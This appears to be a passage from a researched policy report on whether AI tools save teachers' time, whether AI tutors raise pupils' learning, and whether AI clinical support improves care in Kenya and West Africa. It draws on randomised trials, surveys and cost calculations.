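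Most AI tools for teachers are meant to reduce planning, marking and administration, which make up 29% of the working week. Halving all three would free about six hours. But rules and contracts usually set the number of lessons. A full-time teacher in Portugal works 35 hours a week, with 22 for lessons, 2.5 for other school duties and 10.5 for preparing lessons and assessing pupils.

### Two English trials of lesson planning

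*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports the first trial for the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds research in English schools. The trial involved 259 science teachers of pupils aged 11 to 13 in 68 schools. The researchers randomly assigned whole schools, so that teachers who shared a staffroom were in the same group. For ten weeks in the summer of 2024, one group used ChatGPT, with a short guide, to prepare lessons, and the other prepared them without generative AI.

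Teachers recorded their preparation time in weekly online diaries. In the last five weeks, those with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing the science lessons in the study, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the 81.5 minutes the others spent. A panel of science teachers ranked samples of the materials without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference in quality.

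Most participants used ChatGPT to prepare only part of a lesson, such as a quiz, and for only some of the lessons on their timetable. Cutting all planning time by 31% would save a teacher about 1.8 hours in a 41-hour week.

The second trial tested Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free lesson materials for schools in England. It covered 464 primary teachers in 108 schools in autumn 2025, according to EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. Teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, compared with 3.3 hours in the comparison group, and produced materials that were no worse. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so Aila's 49-minute saving was in addition to any time those tools saved. However, the researchers asked both groups not to take new materials from Oak's website, so some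 teachers in the comparison group may have spent longer than usual on planning.

The reported time saving is hard to explain. According to EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two, so Aila would have to save about 28 minutes on each. Teachers without Aila spent an average of only eight minutes preparing each lesson. The saving is possible if teachers used Aila only for the few lessons they had to write from scratch, which take much longer. But teachers knew which group they were in, and that may have influenced what they wrote in their diaries.

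Use of Aila fell during both trials. Experienced teachers often adapt lessons they already have, whereas Aila mainly writes new ones. Teachers who were new to the job or less sure of their subject saved the most time. Aila could therefore help a school that has asked a geography teacher to teach physics, though the school would still need a physics teacher.

### Why surveys find hours and trials find minutes

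American teachers who use AI at least weekly say it saves them an average of 5.9 hours a week, according to a Gallup survey reported in the Walton Family Foundation's *The AI Dividend* (2025). The foundation says this adds up to six weeks over a school year. In a school year of 37 weeks, the total would be about 218 hours, or six weeks of 36 hours. But Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) puts the average American teacher's week at 50 hours, which would make the saving closer to four and a half weeks.

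The survey's 5.9-hour saving also covers all kinds of work, while the trials counted only planning. It applies only to the 32% of teachers who used AI every week, whereas the trials averaged over everyone offered the tool, including teachers who hardly used it. Averaged over all teachers, the weekly users' saving is 1.9 hours each, plus a smaller amount from those who use AI less often.

Self-reported time savings can differ greatly from a trial's, as the estimates for Aila show. *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*, by Booth, reports that about 60 teachers said they were saving around three and a half hours a week when Oak launched the tool. That is four times the saving in the trial, and more than the comparison group spent on all its lesson preparation. The 60 teachers may have had more planning to do than the primary teachers in the trial, and they may also have counted materials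 they would never have made by hand.

### Marking and feedback

The evidence on marking is thinner, and much of it comes from universities. Jisc, a non-profit that supports British universities' computing, has been running a year-long pilot of AI marking at ten universities since autumn 2025, with staff required to oversee every mark. The first results, reported in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), suggest that this oversight is harder than it sounds and that marking this way may save no time in the long run.

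Checking AI marking takes time because the teacher usually has to read the pupil's work to know whether the software is right. In a hypothetical example, a teacher spends four minutes reading each essay and four writing comments. If AI drafts the comments, the teacher still reads the essay, spends a minute checking the draft, and has to rewrite four drafts in ten completely. The average saving is 1.4 minutes per essay, or 42 minutes on thirty essays that would otherwise take four hours.

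In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), secondary school teachers tried an AI grading tool, and 42% said its feedback was not useful, including 18% who called it incorrect or misleading. Many found that the scores did not match the standards they had set, but they still valued the written comments as a first draft.

Software might do better if it only has to choose between two pieces of writing. No More Marking, an English organisation, uses this method, called comparative judgement, to rank a whole class from many such choices. The Research Schools Network reports that AI's choices agreed with human ones 80% to 85% of the time in English and 77% in history. Teachers agreed with each other 85% to 90% of the time in English. The network nevertheless describes the AI as more consistent than people, which these figures don't support. A slightly less reliable ranking may be good enough for a practice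 essay if it saves a weekend of marking, but it is much less acceptable for an exam.

The strongest results concern the quality of feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports an experiment at the University of Michigan that randomly assigned 354 economics students to receive comments on their draft essays from teaching assistants working with or without AI suggestions. The assistants could accept, edit or reject each suggestion. Students in the AI group made better revisions. In a smaller experiment, *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), eleven teaching assistants saw AI drafts only after they had finished grading, when writing comments was optional. They used the drafts to give more feedback rather than work shorter hours, and their students gained. The assistants had little time to save because the grading was already done.

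### Where the saved time goes

In June 2026 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,033 British teachers for Bett, an education technology trade show. About 80% used AI regularly. *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 51% of users said AI had reduced their workload, but only 35% said they worked fewer hours, while 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more. Like doctors with AI scribes, many teachers seem to find their work easier without working shorter hours. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial typically used the time they saved for other planning and teaching tasks, or to reduce their overall workload.

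In Singapore, other work has filled the time teachers saved. Three in four teachers there use AI, about twice the OECD average. Since 2018, Singapore's teachers have cut their marking by about an hour a week and also teach fewer hours, but their total week has grown from 46 to 47.3 hours, with more time going to counselling, clubs, planning and contact with parents. It is unclear from the survey whether AI caused any of these changes. Japanese teachers cut their week by about four hours over the same period, roughly five times the saving in the Aila trial, after what the OECD describes as a considerable government effort to reduce workload.

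The best evidence on hours comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations, including teachers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared how pay and hours changed for AI chatbot users and for similar workers who did not use chatbots. On average, any effect on earnings or recorded hours was smaller than 2%, and there was no significant effect in any occupation. Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

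A limit of 2% does not contradict the English trials, because 49 minutes is 1.7% of the 48.1 hours a week that English teachers worked in 2024. Payroll records probably miss unpaid marking at home, so the Danish figures may not show time saved on it. The records also end before the latest tools appeared.

### Work that AI creates

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that AI created new work for teachers. A large share of the teachers who reported new AI-related tasks said they were trying to detect homework written by AI. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% said AI had added to their workload, mostly through monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it, compared with 4% of non-users across all eleven occupations.

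The problem has probably grown since that survey in late 2024. Kenney (2026) reports in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* that most secondary teachers in the YouGov poll think they have graded AI-written work, and that one teacher in ten said using AI had increased their workload.

Checking whether pupils wrote their own homework can cancel out a modest time saving. A teacher with five classes of thirty who sets each class one piece of homework a week has 150 pieces to mark. Spending ten extra seconds on each to judge who wrote it takes 25 minutes a week, as much as ChatGPT saved the science teachers. Schools could avoid some of this checking by having pupils do more of their assessed writing in class, but that takes up lesson time.

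### What this can do for a teacher shortage

If planning and marking took less time, a government could in principle ask teachers to give more lessons. Preparation and assessment take up 10.5 hours of a Portuguese teacher's 35-hour weekly contract. If AI cut that time by a quarter, the teacher could give about 24 hours of lessons instead of 22, or 9% more, after allowing for preparation for the extra lessons. But teachers would be no better off, and the extra teaching might drive some away.

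Schools could also make classes larger. A school that taught 150 pupils in five classes of 30, instead of six of 25, would need a sixth fewer lessons. Each class would create 20% more marking, but the time saved in the invented essay example would roughly offset that. Pupils would get less of the teacher's attention in lessons, though, and none of these trials tested how that would affect their learning.

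Keeping teachers in the job is the more promising route. The OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025) concludes that working conditions affect teachers' decisions to stay more than salaries do. Suppose a group of schools loses ten teachers a year and can hire only eight. If lighter work persuaded one of the ten to stay, the shortage would grow by one teacher a year instead of two.

Nobody has shown that AI helps schools keep teachers. The English trials lasted ten weeks, too short to see whether more teachers stayed. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged chatbots saw no change in how many people they hired or lost compared with other workplaces. Chatbot users there were more likely to have moved into some new occupations, such as IT support, but not into teaching, which requires years of training. So AI has not yet made recruitment easier either.

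A badly managed rollout could make teacher retention worse. The OECD found that teachers' stress is more closely linked to constant change without support than to shortages of resources. In the YouGov poll, many teachers said their school had given them no training in AI. A head who buys a planning tool could reduce the risk by dropping another task at the same time, such as a report that is no longer used.

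## Can AI tutoring supply the individual teaching that schools cannot afford?

When a pupil gets a maths question wrong, an AI tutor can now help her correct it about as well as an expert human tutor can, and for far less money. But AI tutors have so far done little to raise scores on broad tests. In ordinary schools most pupils hardly use them, and persuading them to do so takes up adults' time, which schools are short of.

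### What tutoring costs

Intensive human tutoring costs American schools about $1,200 to $4,300 per pupil per year. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the price of Khan Academy's practice software with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, at about $15 per pupil. A school could buy the software for about 80 pupils for the price of one place on the cheapest human programme.

The $15 pays only for the licence. In the schools that Oreopoulos and Low studied, pupils used the software in daily remedial sessions, in groups of about four to eight, with a teacher or specialist in charge. Suppose a session lasts half an hour, a group of six meets 150 times a year, and the adult costs $40 an hour. The adult's time comes to $500 per pupil, more than thirty times the price of the licence. These schools already paid for the sessions, so the software added only $15. A school without such sessions would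 have to pay the $500 too.

Human tutoring, the more expensive option, can also have disappointing results. WestEd's *An Evaluation of the Air Tutors Program* (2026) followed American pupils who had received intensive online maths tutoring. A year after the tutoring ended, these pupils, including those who had completed 24 hours or more, scored no better than similar pupils who had not received it.

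### Human tutors with AI suggestions

Tutor CoPilot, a tool from Stanford University, helps human tutors who teach by online text chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can ask the software for ideas about what to say next, then edit or ignore them. In a randomised trial in 2024, 66% of pupils whose tutors had the tool passed a short check at the end of the session, compared with 62% of pupils whose tutors taught as usual, according to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*.

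Pupils of lower-rated tutors gained more. Their pass rate rose by nine percentage points to 65%, almost level with the average for everyone whose tutor had the tool. The tool could therefore help an expanding programme that has to hire less experienced tutors. But the effect on a broad test is probably tiny, roughly 0.024 SD after a full year according to *Tutor CoPilot* (2024). Tutors also complained that some suggestions used language unsuited to the pupil's age.

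Tutor CoPilot can make tutoring time more useful, but it does not reduce the number of tutors a school needs, because every pupil still takes up a tutor's time.

### AI tutors with a human checking each message

Google DeepMind and Eedi, a British company that runs a maths practice website, have twice tested an AI tutor. The AI writes each message to the pupil, and a human tutor reads it before it goes out.

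The larger trial ran from April to July 2026 in ten UK schools, according to The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026). Once a week, 1,179 pupils spent 30 to 35 minutes of a lesson on practice questions, with a teacher in the room. Chance decided what kind of help each pupil would get after a wrong answer for the whole trial:

- the website's standard written help
- a text chat with an expert human tutor
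- a chat with the supervised AI tutor
- a chat with the supervised AI tutor, which also had a summary of the pupil's past mistakes and work habits

After any kind of tutoring, pupils answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% after the standard help. The AI did as well as the human tutors, and the extra information about each pupil made no real difference.

After ten weeks, though, tutored pupils did no better on Star Maths, a standardised test, than those who had the standard help. Pupils with human tutors scored slightly lower than the rest, probably because they covered fewer topics in more depth. Ten sessions amount to less than six hours, so a large gain was unlikely. Eedi's *Launched* announced a trial of 1,525 pupils, but only 916 sat the test both before and after, or about 230 for each kind of help, so the trial could have missed a small gain.

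The first trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), was more favourable to AI. It covered 165 pupils in five schools. Of the pupils helped by the supervised AI, 66.2% solved a new problem on the next topic, compared with 60.7% of those helped by human tutors. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the AI's messages with little or no editing. Eedi suggested that the AI did better because it asked pupils to find their own mistakes, whereas experienced tutors tended to spot the mistake and fix it quickly. This explanation is plausible, but the AI's lead did not reappear in a trial seven times larger.

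A tutor who approves every message instead of writing it saves time, but still has to follow the conversation. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that keeping expert tutors in this role is expensive and "not a scalable solution". In September 2026, Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 pupils in which the AI talks to them directly and a person steps in only if a conversation goes wrong.

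### AI tutors on their own

The results of unsupervised AI tutoring depend on the tool and the setting. *StudentBench* (2026) compared an hour with one of several AI tutors, an hour with a human tutor on a video call, and no tutoring. The participants were preparing for questions from the GRE, an exam for entry to American graduate schools. Those with an AI tutor gained as much as those with a human one. The AI tutors had only simple instructions and chose what to teach.

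A study of maths teaching published in December 2026 was less encouraging. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI teaching as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) attributes this partly to the AI tool's difficulty giving pupils good feedback.

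The best-known early result comes from Harvard University in autumn 2023. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave physics students one lesson in a well-taught class and another from an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Students learned roughly twice as much with the AI, based on a test immediately afterwards. The gain might be much smaller on a broader test, as with Bloom's two-sigma result for human tutoring. Harvard undergraduates are also more used to studying alone than most thirteen-year-olds.

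### Pupils who let the chatbot do the work

An AI tutor can also leave pupils worse off. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested one in a Turkish secondary school, where pupils practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Some had only their notes and textbooks, while others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Pupils with the chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it.

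Suppose a pupil can't see how to begin a problem, so she asks the chatbot for the solution, copies it and moves on. Her practice score rises, but she never works through the step she did not understand, and the exam tests that step. Pupils who used the chatbot this way did not realise that they had learned less, so they had no reason to stop.

A third group had a chatbot with safeguards. Teachers had given it the solution to each problem, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them, and it gave hints without revealing the answer. These pupils scored 127% higher than pupils without AI on the practice problems but about the same in the exam, so the safeguards prevented the harm.

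Later research suggests that the problem is common but avoidable. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* reviewed more than 800 papers and found only 20 strong causal studies. It reports that pupils often do better while they have the AI, but that results are mixed once they lose it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a University of Maryland trial in which 15 of 30 professors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses. Their students became less engaged and got lower grades.

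In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses. Among 7,200 students over three semesters, those with the tools did better in supervised exams taken without AI. A lecturer who knows where students go wrong can design a tool that helps them there, but this takes time, and schoolteachers have less to spare than lecturers. In England, the EEF has set up a £2.5 million fund for research on generative AI and learning, including how much pupils rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves.

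### Two years with Khanmigo

The table orders the main trials by how soon and how narrowly researchers tested what pupils had learned.

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor CoPilot | 1,800 pupils | Tutors without the tool | End of each session | 66% passed, against 62% |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 students | A class | End of the lesson | About twice the gain |
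| *StudentBench* | 2,383 students | Human tutors | After one hour | Equal gains |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils | No AI | Exam after practice | 17% lower, or no change with safeguards |
| Eedi, 2026 | 1,179 pupils | Written help | Star Maths after ten weeks | No gain |
| Khanmigo | About 2,500 pupils | Other remedial lessons | Standardised tests over two years | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |

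Gains tend to be smaller on broader or later tests, which few trials have used. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a review of 44 studies of AI's effect on learning, of which 31 lasted eight weeks or less.

The Khanmigo trial took place in 18 middle schools (for pupils aged about 11 to 14) in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which year groups would use the software in remedial maths sessions. The other year groups kept their usual sessions, which in most schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

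The effect was too small to detect in the first year and about 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised for longer. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for pupils who stayed in the sessions throughout the second year. They assume that pupils who left part-way kept none of the benefit, so the estimate is probably a little high.

Khanmigo seems to have contributed little. Per hour of practice, pupils gained about as much as earlier research had found for Khan Academy without the AI tutor. Pupils who mastered more skills improved more. After adjusting for skills mastered, Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because pupils chose how much to chat.

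The way pupils used Khanmigo helps to explain the result. In the second year, 96% of pupils wrote to it at least once, but the typical pupil did so in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk" ("I don't know").

Khanmigo withholds answers for the reason the Turkish trial made clear, and this may partly explain why pupils avoid it. In January 2026 Khan Academy set the chat window to open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils used Khanmigo.

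AI may do more by choosing the exercises. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* compared pupils whose software chose each new problem to suit them with pupils who worked through a fixed sequence. The first group scored 0.15 SD higher in a written exam taken without AI, with no extra lesson time or work for teachers. Pupils did not have to ask for this kind of help, which probably made it easier to deliver.

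### Why most pupils get too little practice

Most AI tutors reach far fewer pupils than Khanmigo did. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026) cites a study of 181,000 pupils with access to a maths practice platform. Only 5% reached the recommended 30 minutes a week, and 41% never logged on. If software works well for that 5%, a supplier can truthfully publish an impressive result that is little evidence of its effect on the other 95%.

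Pupils may not use an AI tutor even when schools set aside time for it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which primary school pupils had at least two half-hour sessions a week set aside for an AI reading tutor. Among pupils who worked alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. The trials therefore show very little about how well the tutor teaches reading.

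A maths tutor called Goblins did better. Barshay reports that half of 6,000 pupils in an Arizona school district solved at least two problems a week with it. Pupils could speak to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish and other languages, and their teachers chose the problems. But only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

Pupils who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may have been keener on maths. The research organisation that commissioned the study described this difference as about three extra months of learning. Such conversions are unreliable, because Eedi equates 0.30 SD with about four months, while *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* equates 0.15 SD with as much as six to nine.

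### What adults add, and what their time costs

A tutor sitting beside a pupil can see when he stops working, while an AI tutor in a chat window mostly has to wait for him to write or answer wrongly. A human tutor can also encourage him when he is tired of the work, and he may turn up partly because someone he knows is expecting him. According to the National Student Support Accelerator, pupils in Washington, D.C. were 7% less likely to be absent on days when they had tutoring with a person.

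Teachers also make pupils accountable for practice. In the study of 181,000 pupils, differences between teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57% of the variation in use. Eedi ran two trials of its practice platform and found a significant gain in only one. In that trial, teachers used homework results in their lessons, for example by starting the next day with the question that most pupils had got wrong. In the other trial, only 33% of teachers used the platform in class.

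Robinson and colleagues tested whether a helper could get pupils to use the AI reading tutor. Each helper sat with two to five pupils, checked their progress and encouraged them, but did not teach reading. The pupils used the software for about one extra minute a week in one district and four in the other, and their reading did not improve.

On the planned schedule of two half-hour sessions a week, each pupil needed 12 to 30 minutes of a helper's time for those extra minutes. The helpers were after-school programme staff in one district and older pupils who gave up free periods in the other. The AI did the teaching, but the schools still had to find people to help with the sessions.

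Supervision costs less per pupil if one adult can watch many pupils. In both the Khanmigo and Eedi trials, a teacher was in the room while the pupils practised, so she could not teach another class at the same time, even if she had little to do. A school saves teachers' time only if a teacher can supervise a larger group than she could teach, or help some pupils while the others practise. The trials did not test how many pupils one adult can keep on task.

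### Whether weaker pupils gain

Pupils who are behind need tutoring most, and they are often the least likely to use an AI tutor. In the trials by Robinson and colleagues, the pupils who used the software when working alone tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. Simply giving everyone access could widen the gap between a school's stronger and weaker pupils, even if the software helps everyone who uses it.

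The Khanmigo trial is more encouraging because it was confined to pupils in remedial maths. Their gains did not vary detectably with their starting scores, although the trial was too small to rule out moderate differences. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* says that the lowest scorers gained most in its British trials, by about 0.4 SD. However, Eedi is describing its own product, and tutored pupils as a whole showed no gain on a standardised test in the 2026 trial.

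In that trial, tutored girls did slightly better on Star Maths than girls with the standard help, while tutored boys did worse, especially those with human tutors. The researchers regard this finding as tentative. Some boys may see a chat that opens after every mistake as a sign of failure, and typing suits confident writers.

*Bridging the Gap*, a trial of Eedi's AI tutor in about 236 classes in UK state schools, should provide better evidence. It runs from September 2026 to June 2027 and will look specifically at pupils from low-income families. Pupils can also ask for a live human tutor.

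### England's tutoring programme

Without waiting for those results, the British government announced a trial of AI tutoring tools in England's schools in 2026. It aims to reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils aged 13 to 15 within two years and give them some of the tutoring that other families buy privately. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported in June that the government had chosen the developers, so it is too early to know what pupils have learned from the programme. Researchers quoted by Tes in December called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking".

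Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports that professional tutors want the government to consult them because they fear the tools will have too little human oversight and put pupils' safety at risk. Oversight would make the programme more expensive. If an adult supervised each group of ten pupils for one hour a week over 30 weeks, 450,000 pupils would need 1.35 million hours of supervision a year, or 900 people working 1,500 hours each. Schools could avoid hiring them by using the software in existing maths lessons, but pupils would then lose some of their teacher's lesson.

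NFER's *Evaluation of Whizz Education* tested Maths-Whizz, an older tutoring program without generative AI, with 10,369 primary pupils in 63 English schools. Pupils given the program made one extra month's progress. A trial that compared AI tutors only with ordinary revision could not show whether they improve on software like this. The government could find out by giving some schools the same exercises without the AI chat, and by publishing how many minutes a week pupils in both groups practised.

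## Does AI add more where doctors and teachers are scarcest?

In Nigeria and Ghana, pupils who used AI tutors gained more than pupils in most American trials, although both studies were small. In Kenya, an AI that checks clinicians' decisions improved their treatment plans but did not detectably improve patients' recovery. All these trials took place in clinics and schools that already had staff, so they only partly test the claim that AI matters most where no professional is available.

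The argument that AI adds more in these places is that an average AI tutor adds little for a child with a good teacher but may add a lot for a child who would otherwise get no help. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.9 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The opposing argument is that software can do little without electricity, laboratory tests and medicines, which are often scarce in the same places.

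### Missing knowledge as well as missing time

The argument that cost rations professional time depends on professionals knowing what to do, which is only partly true in many poorer countries. When researchers sent actors with rehearsed symptoms to clinics in India, Kenya and elsewhere, clinicians often mismanaged common conditions such as childhood diarrhoea and tuberculosis. World Bank surveys in seven African countries found that many primary teachers had not mastered the curriculum they taught. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented occur among people who had already reached a health service.

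Clinicians may treat patients poorly even when they know the right treatment. Indian clinicians have described better treatment in interviews than they gave to the actors. In 2019–20, Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, added automatic reminders for some common conditions to its record system, without using AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines there rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the time, but such a fast rise suggests that many clinicians needed a prompt more than further training.

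### An AI that checks clinicians in Nairobi

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, provide most primary care in Kenya. At Penda they type their findings into an electronic record. A tool called AI Consult sends each completed part of the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow marks advice that the clinician can choose to read. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician makes every decision.

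Penda and OpenAI studied the tool together in early 2025, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. About half of the clinicians had access to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of an almost identical version with 103 clinical officers from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis.

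| | Penda and OpenAI study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Clinicians' decisions, as judged from their notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Better diagnoses and treatment plans with AI |
| Patients who did badly | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed in 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
| Median time with the clinician | 16.4 minutes with AI, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |

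The differences in how patients did could easily be due to chance in both studies.

The figures in the first study imply that, without the tool, doctors reviewing the notes found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. With the tool, about half of visits still contained a treatment error. These rates are uncertain because two doctors reading the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error. The tool also prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some apparent errors may have been missing details that clinicians then added.

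The randomised trial counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient returned with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or hospital care, or came to harm. Raw failure rates were slightly lower for clinicians without AI. But the two groups worked in different mixes of clinics, and after adjusting for this, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Detecting an effect on hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

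One reason for the small effect is that clinicians often did not act on the advice. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 20% fully and 57% partly, and ignored the rest. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases, so clinicians must often have disregarded at least part of some good advice. A newer model would probably give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it.

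Clinicians who had the tool may also have learned from it. In the Penda and OpenAI study, the share of their visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians who could not see the warnings. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. If so, some of the benefit might remain even if the clinic stopped paying for the software.

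### Better visits or more visits

The two Nairobi studies give evidence about the quality of each visit, but neither shows that clinicians saw more patients. If a clinician with AI Consult took 16.4 minutes per patient instead of 13.0, she could see 29 patients in a fully booked eight-hour shift instead of 37. The randomised trial found no such slowdown, perhaps because clinicians were more used to the tool by then.

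Better care could still free appointments if fewer patients had to come back. In the Penda and OpenAI study, 6.0% of patients whose clinicians used AI made an unplanned return visit, about the same as the 6.2% among patients whose clinicians did not. To make room for many more visits, software would have to handle some patients itself or let less trained staff treat them safely. The Nairobi studies tested neither approach.

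In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortage of health workers at about 5.6 million and says the tools can help staff follow complex guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) quotes the goal as making care "much higher quality, and if possible, twice as efficient". The Nairobi studies give some support for higher quality but none for doubled efficiency.

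Six months after the launch, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) described the programme's plans but gave no results. The programme could eventually provide the evidence that the Nairobi trial could not. If only half of the clinics got the tools at first, and each saw 100 patients a week, the programme would cover 100,000 patients in a week. Researchers could then compare deaths, hospital admissions and the number of patients seen in clinics with and without the tools.

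### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis screening is a clearer case of software doing a missing specialist's work. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI replaced the second radiologist on most mammograms, but many places where tuberculosis is common have no radiologist to read chest X-rays. In 2021 the WHO recommended software as an alternative to a human reader for digital chest X-rays used to screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis.

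A suspicious X-ray does not confirm tuberculosis, so the patient also needs a laboratory test, usually of coughed-up sputum. In a hypothetical example, a mobile team X-rays 1,000 people, ten of whom have tuberculosis. The software flags nine of them, along with 30% of the 990 healthy people. That leaves 306 people to test instead of 1,000, and no radiologist has to read the images. But if the laboratory can run only 100 tests a week, the last people flagged will wait three weeks, and some may never return for their results.

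### Two tutoring trials in West Africa

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme of after-school English lessons for pupils aged about 15 in Benin City, Nigeria. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp, in Ghana. It gives short lessons and practice questions, then a hint and a worked solution if the pupil gets stuck.

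| | Nigeria, 2024 | Ghana, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4 | Rori |
| Time offered | Twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks | Two 30-minute sessions a week between tests in February and August |
| Pupils tested at the end | 759 | 477 |
| Gain | 0.24 SD in English | 0.36 SD in maths |
| Cost per pupil | $48, or $9 for each extra pupil | About $5 a year for each extra pupil |
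| Teachers' role | Set the first prompt, kept pupils on task | Helped with technical problems |

Pupils in the Nigerian study gained 0.21 SD on their school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. The often-quoted gain of 0.31 SD comes from a test written for the programme. That test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the pupils had been using for six weeks, so the exam result is more convincing.

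De Simone and colleagues say that the English gain equals about a year and a half of ordinary schooling. That implies Nigerian pupils normally gain about 0.16 SD a year, so the gain equals this much schooling partly because pupils learn so little in ordinary lessons. They also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full school year of sessions. This assumes that every extra session would help as much as the first twelve did on average, and the top of the range would exceed Bloom's two-sigma result for human tutors.

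In Nigeria, 64% of the pupils offered the sessions completed the final test, but only 50% of the comparison group did. The effect remained positive when De Simone and colleagues allowed for the missing pupils. When one large school was left out, the gain on the whole test fell from 0.31 to about 0.16 standard deviations.

The main weakness of the Ghanaian study is that 11 schools, not individual pupils, were randomly assigned, but the researchers compared pupils as if each had been assigned separately. Five schools used Rori and six did not, so one unusually good or bad school could shift the result considerably. One of the researchers worked for Rising Academies, which makes Rori and runs the schools.

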